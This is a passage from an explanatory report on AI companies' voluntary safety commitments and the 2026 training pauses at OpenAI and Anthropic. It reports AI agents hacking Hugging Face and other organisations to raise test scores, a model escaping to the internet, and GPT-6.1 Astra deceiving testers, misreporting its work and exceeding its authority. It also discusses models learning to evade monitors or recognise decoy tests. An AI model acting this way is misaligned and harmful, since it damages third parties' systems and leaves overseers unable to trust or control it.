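| **White House Accord, 2026** | None | An outside auditor working with each company |

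A company that broke any of these promises faced no fine, but it risked its reputation and perhaps stricter laws later.

### OpenAI's offer to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It made the promise because it worried that the final stage of building AGI would become a race without time for precautions.

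Keeping this promise would not pause AGI development, because the other project would continue with OpenAI's help. But it would reduce the number of competitors and the hostility between them, and in *Racing to the Precipice* both changes usually lower the probability of disaster.

The trigger would be hard to apply. OpenAI would have to estimate a competitor's chances from outside and decide whether it approved of that competitor's values, knowing that favourable judgements on both would end its own attempt to be first. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and named no one else to make these judgements.

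OpenAI kept the clause, along with the rest of its charter, when it restructured, according to *November update*, a comparison of the terms by the campaign group Not For Private Gain. The group also lists attorney general oversight of the nonprofit's control over the company. It is unclear whether an attorney general could use that power to make OpenAI help a competitor.

OpenAI still had the charter on its website in June 2026, but the newer principles it published that April do not include the charter's offer to stop competing. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is closer to a coordinated pause than the charter's offer was, but it is only a prediction and specifies no condition that would trigger a pause. Altman also promised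 to be transparent about when and why OpenAI's operating principles change, yet he did not mention the offer to stop competing.

### What companies told the White House in 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined a year later. The commitments included red-teaming (having insiders and outsiders probe models for dangerous behaviour), sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights from theft. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The commitments did not require a company to stop work on a model that tested badly.

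The government set up no way to monitor the commitments, so Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked the companies' adherence in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, making 480 judgements each. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

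The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which market forces already encourage. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share non-public information with the government, by letting the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly.

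Companies scored worst on security. Eleven showed no evidence of meeting any of the three indicators on protecting model weights, and none met all three. The paper gives the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The higher figure can't be right, because the other five companies met at most two indicators each, so the average could not exceed 21%.

The companies had also promised to support initiatives that help citizens understand AI's nature, capabilities, limitations and impact. This promise was the closest to AI risk education, and Wang and colleagues found no company that had demonstrably kept it.

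A low score may mean that a company did not disclose its work. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and publishing too much about security could help thieves. Some high scores are generous. Companies that made no AI-generated images or sound still got credit for marking them, and Meta got a point for protecting children although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The scores also cannot show whether a company changed its behaviour because of the promise. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

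The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its members averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Again, this may be because the companies with the most developed safety work were the ones that joined. The Forum lets members share information about risks and publishes technical reports on how to carry out safety commitments, but it has no authority to stop a member's training run.

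### The promise made in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework stating which severe risks they would consider intolerable. The UK government, which announced the commitments with South Korea, said the companies had also committed, in the most extreme circumstances, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risks below their thresholds. Four more companies signed later.

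In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, rivals would also pause work on similar models, but the Seoul promise required each company to stop only its own work. The companies also set their own thresholds, taking advice from governments and others as they thought appropriate, so a company could avoid ever having to stop by setting its thresholds high.

TechRepublic reported in *AI Seoul Summit* that the signatories agreed to be accountable and "appropriately transparent to external actors, including governments". The agreement gave outsiders a reason to ask questions but no power to inspect a training run.

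The frameworks were due before the next summit, in France in February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the original 16 companies, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the promise.

By December 2025, some ten months after the deadline, only twelve of the 20 signatories had kept their promise to publish a framework for severe risks, which is about the easiest promise to check. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the testing group METR (formerly ARC Evals), named six that had published no framework. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework dealt with AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight signatories that had failed to publish, including all three Chinese ones.

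In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Low scores are understandable in such a young field. It is more serious that the commitments were often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

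*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends that companies turn their promises into specific controls, which could make outside reviews more effective. A promise to protect model weights, for example, might become a list of people allowed to use them and a monthly check of the access records. Finance companies already undergo reviews of this kind. However, the company, or a firm it hires, would still design the controls, and a reviewer could confirm that the company had followed them without showing that they were adequate.

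### Clauses that depend on rivals

Anthropic had published the first framework of this type, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required Anthropic to adopt a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, if a model became capable enough to be dangerous in a particular way. According to the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fall behind.

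The policy had an exception from the start, and Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* how it widened. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 Anthropic could consider lowering its safeguards if any other developer reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also press the US government to act.

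The wider exception would protect Anthropic from falling behind a careless competitor. But if every developer had one, the least careful of the capable companies would set the standard for all of them. In the earlier example of Alder, Birch and Cedar, if Cedar approached a threshold without safeguards, Alder could relax its own, which would give Birch a second reason to do the same. Each company would also decide for itself whether its rivals' safeguards were equivalent, with incomplete information and a commercial interest in finding them inadequate.

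When the Seoul deadline arrived, critics found language with a similar effect in other companies' frameworks. The Seoul promise, as the governments announced it, included no exception for a company whose rivals were doing worse.

### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed the general pledge. It now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from the measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt, and says of those measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but turned the stronger security that would protect model weights from hostile states into a recommendation for the whole industry.

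Anthropic still promises to delay work in two cases, both concerning models that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that argument for its own model, Anthropic will delay for as long as it needs to match their safety.

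Neither promise applies to a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for. Both promises also require strong evidence, which makes them less likely to take effect because developers keep much of their work secret. Doubt about competitors is now a reason to continue, whereas under the old policy doubt about a model's safety was a reason to stop.

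The change of starting point matters even though both versions depended on what rivals did. Under the old rule, two companies that start with strong safeguards and relax them only if the other does worse can both stay careful indefinitely. If they start with weaker safeguards and strengthen them only when the other does, they can stay careless just as long. Anthropic partly addresses this by promising a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at a similar cost, although it will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

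### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reading

Anthropic mainly argues that it faces the competitive problem from the two-company game. It says that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that it was responding to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

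Anthropic's experience with thresholds is evidence about whether a test can trigger a pause. Anthropic (2026) found that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the models posed little risk, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic took precautions anyway. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its evidence was too uncertain for that.

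Some of the safeguards were also impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND's conclusion that the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Williams and Freund report another of Anthropic's reasons, that the old policy discouraged honesty because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced the company to pay for expensive safeguards or stop.

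In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and some concluded that such promises from AI developers are worthless. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself.

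Karnofsky is right that the policy was never irrevocable, but his defence fits the 2024 text better than the 2023 one, whose exception covered only an emergency. Anthropic also encouraged the stricter reading when its summary of the 2024 revision said it was keeping its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Readers who missed the exception had good reason to think the company would stop.

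Anthropic says it had not yet faced the choice between pausing alone and letting less careful rivals overtake it. If so, it withdrew the promise before it had to keep it. That is less serious than breaking the promise, but a rival deciding whether to stop has little reason to rely on a promise that a developer can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May 2026.

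Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer honesty about that to a promise it would not keep. They also value the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must explain every three to six months why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. The reports cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use.

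But a report is a weak substitute for a pause. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been credible evidence that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have spurred action on the competitive problem. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead would cause less alarm. They also worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments and leave out the reports.

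Anthropic still does most of the judging. Its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and an oversight trust must also approve it if the decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. Outside experts must review a report only if it covers one of the highly capable models and leaves out important information. About once a year, a separate outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe.

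After dropping the pledge, Anthropic could still choose to stop, and it halted some work later in 2026. In November its chief executive wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he gave no test for reaching that conclusion (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and to keep them from breaking into computer systems or gaining unintended access, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent auditor or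 evaluator also assesses it, and a committee of independent directors receives their reports.

The companies promised to fix any problems these people find, but did not promise to stop training in the meantime or to abandon a model they cannot fix. Five of the six had made that stronger promise as original signatories of the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They have not formally withdrawn it, but under the newer text an auditor has no reason to ask whether a company should have stopped.

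The Accord improves on Seoul by giving an outside assessor a regular role. However, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common way of testing. Two companies with equally dangerous models could therefore get different verdicts. The signatories plan to meet to develop shared standards, which would help if the standards set limits that no model's test results may exceed.

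Trump described the Accord as "morally binding" (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), but it created no new regulatory requirements. The law firm Crowell & Moring calls it voluntary and notes that the president described the approach as "self-policing" (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

### What the promises did achieve

Voluntary promises have changed some of what companies do before a crisis. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build filters that block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. Its own standard, which it first applied in May 2025, required these filters. Some other companies have since added filters against biological weapons. This is Anthropic's account of its own success, but the filters are a specific safeguard that it had tied to a written condition.

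The promises also spread to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's. Amodei attributes this sort of imitation partly to recruitment. When people choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. That could explain why rivals copy a published policy or a new kind of test, which they can do without giving up much. He gives no example of a company matching a rival's decision to stop.

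Lawmakers then drew on the frameworks. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act all build on the idea that frontier developers should write down how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company can withdraw a voluntary framework at any time, but it must have one where the law requires it.

The frameworks' vagueness may have carried over into the laws, though, since developers still write much of the content themselves. Stelling and colleagues found that a company could score 54%, three times the median, just by adopting the best practices already in use among its peers. Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal duties. Its more ambitious safety goals remain voluntary, so it can change them without asking a regulator.

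## The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their work over safety concerns several times in the second half of 2026. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any of its AI development for that reason. Some of these pauses overlapped, but each was unilateral and did not depend on the other company's. The technology writer Siegler noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) that there was no formal agreement to slow down.

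Most of the pauses followed security incidents. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face to try to raise their scores. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations during security tests.

| Company and date | Work stopped | Work that continued | Length | Stated reason | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, from 20 July** | Research jobs in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet | Jobs moved to tighter controls | Short for some jobs, weeks for others | The Hugging Face attack | Company's account |
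| **OpenAI, July–August** | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Safeguard tests and other research | Two weeks | Securing research systems and extending monitoring | Company's account |
| **OpenAI, until 28 August** | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs | Start date not given | Need for more evidence of alignment and security | Company's account |
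| **OpenAI, from 7 August** | Work on Astra outside high-security systems | Astra work inside them, and work on other models | Varied by job | Astra's possible hacking ability | Company's account |
| **Anthropic, after the July incidents** | External hacking tests of unreleased models | Internal tests, after a brief halt | Over by 31 August, according to Reuters | Claude's three break-ins | Company's account |
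| **Anthropic, after the July incidents** | Higher-risk training exercises | Other training | Several weeks, longer for some | Adding monitoring that training would not teach models to evade | Company's account |
| **OpenAI, 20 September** | Training and internal tool use for its most capable models | Product releases | 11 days | A research model reached the internet | Company's account |
| **OpenAI, 28 September** | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Release of a smaller GPT-6.1 model | No end date | Deception and exceeding its authority | Anyone can see it is not on sale |
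| **Anthropic, November to January** | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks | A higher safety standard | Company's account |
| **Anthropic, announced 30 November** | Using a new model for capability research | Using it for safety and security work | First 14 days after each model's training | Slowing AI's contribution to its own development | Company's account |

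Where the last column gives the company's account, no outsider is known to have confirmed the halt.

### OpenAI's summer halts

On 20 July OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company temporarily shut down the container service, which supplies sealed-off environments for training. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, a model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards success. A model practising with real tools can attack real computers if its environment is badly sealed.

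OpenAI has given slightly different explanations for this pause. On 30 July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said the Hugging Face incident had forced the company to pause training. On 18 August, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", Fortune reported. The company also pointed to its unreleased model Astra, which it suspected of having "Critical" hacking ability. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

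The dates support Altman's explanation. OpenAI concluded only on the night before 7 August that it could not rule out Critical ability, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By then Altman had been talking about a pause for at least a week. An accident caused the first halt, and the test results led to further restrictions on Astra.

Those further restrictions are the closest real case to the first step of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which a developer pauses after a failed test. According to Fortune, OpenAI's safety framework had committed it to pausing development at the Critical level. But OpenAI kept working on Astra on systems that met the new security rules, and on 18 August many Astra jobs were still waiting to move to such systems. Rivals did not take the scheme's next step, which is to pause their similar models.

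OpenAI's researchers also found other uses for the computing power. In the training jobs OpenAI analysed, the amount allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the week after 7 August. The amount for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The July shutdown had reduced training much more, because it affected a service that many projects shared.

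Switching to weaker models reduces the immediate danger, but researchers can still save what they learn for the next powerful model, a loophole that worried Alaga and Schuett. OpenAI concludes that discussions about pacing should cover what happens to the freed computing power.

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). By then it had confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. It released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after first raising the alarm.

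OpenAI set the conditions for resuming and itself judged that it had met them. Some of its evidence came from decoys, which gave a model a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement if Astra took the decoys for real systems, but a model that recognised the test could also have avoided them.

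### The September pause and the shelved model

On 20 September OpenAI paused again, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research systems. According to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from their sealed environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked.

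The August repairs had therefore left serious gaps, though OpenAI had considered them sufficient to restart its largest run. The second pause made some other companies safer, because one of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool used in popular web software, and its maintainers released a corrected version after OpenAI reported it. But the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had not verified OpenAI's repairs when they described other weaknesses in its internal systems on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

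OpenAI resumed training three weeks before it announced on 23 October that it had done so. A rival that had paused in solidarity and was relying on public announcements could have stayed idle for those three weeks.

OpenAI still released products during the 11 days when training was on hold. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026), the company released GPT-6 Sol and Luna, two models smaller than Astra, in the week before 29 September.

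On 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its assigned task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

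Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. The next version's results are a reason not to assume that alignment improves with each release. The decision also shows that a developer will sometimes give up a planned launch because of a test. It did not cover the whole GPT-6.1 series, since the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra was out by late October (Willison, 2026).

### Anthropic's halts and its delayed training run

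When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it too had halted some work after the July incidents. The training exercises had been on hold for several weeks by then, so Anthropic had probably already stopped them when it made the statement about its guardrails. Its halt was narrower than OpenAI's, but OpenAI could not have known to take it into account.

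The hacking tests needed better isolation from real websites. Anthropic added a classifier, a program that detects when a model is trying to escape and stops the test. According to Dey's Reuters report, *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*, Anthropic resumed external tests after adding these safeguards, but Gizmodo reported that the same announcement gave no date for ending the pause.

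Monitoring the training exercises was harder, because a model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it may learn to avoid being caught. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a version of the classifier that Anthropic built, meant to avoid encouraging this. Most training then resumed, but some high-risk exercises stayed on hold until staff could review them or the company could update the classifier.

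On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next frontier model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, he said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted to protect its model weights better and improve alignment first. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to this work and was moving more than 100 others.

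Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that it would make up for some of the delay. He said Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by January, UA.News reported. The delay therefore lasts until at least January, and Anthropic alone decides whether it has made enough progress to end it then.

Anthropic also adopted a rule that, for the first 14 days after training a model, it will not use that model for research into making AI more capable, but may use it for safety, compliance and security work. The rule interrupts the cycle in which each model helps to build the next, and Amodei compares it to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction. Two weeks is short, though he suggests that the period could grow. The rule would also achieve little if researchers could use an almost finished version of the model before training ends.

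In the same essay, Amodei still opposes a full halt, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might develop the technology first, the benefits are large, and he thinks safe development is possible. Anthropic's postponement pauses one activity as part of a policy of pacing development.

### Whether rivals slowed down

These halts look like a natural experiment, since some leading developers stopped work while others were free to continue. Meta, for instance, had released Muse Spark 1.3 by early September, about a month after disclosing that a Muse model had hacked another company during a test. According to Willison, the new model ranked above GPT-6 Astra on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of general ability.

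OpenAI's pause does not explain why Meta got ahead. Astra was already largely built, and the large training run that OpenAI held back until 28 August was for later versions. OpenAI was also releasing models at the time. Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on sale by early September, scored five points higher than Astra on the same index.

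A rival that released less would be just as hard to interpret. Siegler thought in August that Google had fallen behind again, perhaps because of internal politics or a lack of focus. If so, Google might release a model late because it was struggling, not because it was holding back. Microsoft and Amazon said they were comfortable letting others lead, but both are large investors in OpenAI and Anthropic. Chinese developers, which Amodei puts six to 12 months behind American ones, would probably keep releasing models to catch up whether or not an American company paused.

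Release timing is weak evidence of cause for other reasons too. A model released in September may reflect decisions made months earlier. Several companies had suffered similar incidents, so they might have tightened security at the same time without responding to one another. Rivals often learned about a halt too late to respond to it, as with Anthropic's summer pause. The dates when each company's training runs started and stopped would be more useful.

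The response to Anthropic's November delay was more public. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal for flexible limits on superintelligence. UA.News does not report a matching delay at OpenAI. Anthropic's delay was to run into January, so rivals' releases before the end of December could show very little about its effect.

### What the halts cost

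OpenAI says the new security measures caused "great cost and delays", but gives no sum. Its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The main resource Anthropic reports using is staff time. It assigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy from early April, in addition to the people it moved in the autumn. The April assignment came before the July incidents, so they cannot have been the reason for it.

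The summer halts did not prevent Anthropic from raising $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, the largest sum any company had raised in a share listing. Investors might have paid even more if it had never paused. The sale does not show how they viewed the pretraining delay, because Amodei announced that 11 days later.

Government restrictions probably interrupted sales more than the voluntary pauses did. Earlier in the year, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full launch of GPT-5.6, Fortune reported. In most of the voluntary pauses, the companies postponed research or future products and kept selling existing models. This made the pauses affordable, but it also makes them weak evidence of how the companies would behave if stopping meant losing current revenue.

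Amodei says that six weeks is substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and 12% to 23% of the six-to-12-month gap with Chinese developers. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, as Anthropic estimates, a rival that kept working through the six weeks would finish with models able to handle tasks about 27% longer than at the start.

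These figures support his claim about the competitive risk, but they probably overstate what Anthropic gives up because they leave out any progress the company makes during the delay. Its smaller-scale research continues, and it may start its January run with better methods than it would have had in November. The actual loss will be clearer when the model comes out, but even then nobody will know exactly when it would otherwise have appeared.

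### Sceptical readings

Siegler lists several explanations that cynics give for the summer slowdown. The companies might be trying to stop rivals from following them, cutting spending before going public, or running out of computing power. He also allows that they may simply dislike what they see in their newest models.

The spending explanation fits badly with OpenAI's figures. After restricting Astra, the company put most of the freed computing power to other uses, so it saved little. Anthropic's November delay came after its listing, too late to improve the accounts investors had already seen. A shortage of computing power is harder to rule out, because a company short of chips might welcome a reason to move them to other projects. But such a company would also have good reason to avoid monitoring that uses so many chips.

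Others suspect that the pauses were marketing or an attempt to shape regulation. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". The economist Alex Tabarrok replies to such critics that companies usually capture their regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas people are debating AI rules openly. His reply concerns new laws and doesn't establish why a company would delay its own model. The pauses had mixed value as advertising because OpenAI and Anthropic had to admit that they had lost control of agents during tests.

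OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, since customers don't want an assistant that misreports its work or does things they have not authorised. OpenAI may have withheld the model for their sake and its own, so the decision does not show that it would withhold a dangerous model that customers liked.

Much of the work during the halts was security repair, which any company might do after a break-in. OpenAI could finish one round of repairs in 11 days because its engineers knew roughly what they had to fix. Still, both companies accepted delays for this work, and OpenAI stopped a second time when its first repairs proved inadequate.

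Anthropic's delay is harder to explain as a response to a break-in, because it was planned and alignment was part of its purpose. thezvi still objects to the wider strategy, arguing that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence while trying to lead a race for better safety, and so encourages competitors to do both. Anthropic does not answer that objection by delaying for six weeks. It would answer it better if it found its safeguards inadequate in January and held back its next model while competitors went ahead.

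## The 2026 plans to slow the whole frontier

Amodei and Altman both halted some of their companies' work in 2026, and both argue that restraint by one company is not enough. Between June and November, people who build frontier models published five plans that would slow every leading developer or prepare ways to do so. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the most advanced AI.

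| Plan | Whom it would bind | What it would limit | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic Institute essay, June** | Leading developers in several countries | Frontier development, by slowing or briefly pausing it | Not settled |
| **Employees' letter, July** | Nobody yet | Nothing yet; it requests tools for slowing down | Not settled |
| **Amodei's three steps, September** | Anthropic, then developers in democracies, then other countries if possible | The rate of unchecked progress | Companies and governments, with embedded evaluators checking |
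| **Amodei's five principles, November** | American companies at or near the frontier | Models too capable for their safeguards, and the use of new models to build successors | A government agency |
| **Altman and Brockman's limits, November** | Developers that adopt a shared standard | How capable models become before safeguards catch up | Not settled |
| **Sanders–Casar bill, September** | Developers under American law | Superintelligence permanently, and other advanced development until federal rules exist | The federal government |

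### An option to slow down

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warned in *When AI builds itself*, the Anthropic Institute's June essay, that AI systems might soon improve themselves without human oversight (SiliconANGLE, 2026). They wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development (quoted in manton, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, 2026). Anthropic expected to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

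According to Scientific American, Anthropic loosely modeled its plan on the arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Governments signed those agreements, and each side could count the other's missiles. Anthropic gave few specifics, and it is much harder to say what an inspector would count inside an AI company.

A developer that offers to slow down if others do doesn't have to change anything until another developer slows down. If every developer makes the same offer, they can all keep racing without breaking it. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms, told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine. Manton found it convenient that Anthropic's revenue would continue while its competitors paused. But that is true of any developer with paying customers, and companies are more likely to accept a pause that leaves them solvent.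 The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that Anthropic was right to warn but understated both the risks and the barriers to controlling the technology.

In late July, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One version lists 1,171 signatories, and Fist and Khan later counted more than 1,300 in *Should we pace AI self improvement*. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. They wanted the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development, including technical methods and institutions. They did not ask for a pause, and the letter did not require any company to act.

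Some signatories added comments, which show that they understood the request differently. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed to create common knowledge that coordination might become necessary, and wanted companies to start designing it before the government got involved. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who is not American, valued American support for the effort as a way to protect the free world's liberties. The letter is good evidence that many insiders want a way to slow AI development, but it doesn't show how many would use it now.

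### Amodei's three steps

In September Amodei asked for an actual slowdown because of the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing role in building its successors. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

In Amodei's first step, each frontier company would take in embedded evaluators, who would check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI followed. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei acknowledged that some of this would need government help because of legal obstacles. In the third step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian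 ones, as far as they can verify compliance, while the United States keeps its export controls.

The evaluators could make a later limit easier to trust, but they would not slow anyone by themselves. The slowdown comes in the second step, for which Amodei named no speed limit. He hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability.

### Five principles for a law

By November Amodei wanted Congress to act. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile article on a conservative commentary site, gives a detailed summary of the five principles he proposed:

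1. A company assesses the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and publicly discloses serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The government may block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
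3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who may work for the government or for licensed private organisations.
4. A company waits before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
5. An agency sets capability thresholds and the safety and security requirements that go with them. It blocks models that cross a threshold without meeting the requirements, even if they present no imminent danger.

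The fifth principle would slow the frontier most, because an agency could hold back a model until the model's safeguards were adequate. Amodei prefers it to a cap on computing power and suggests giving this authority to the AI safety body at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

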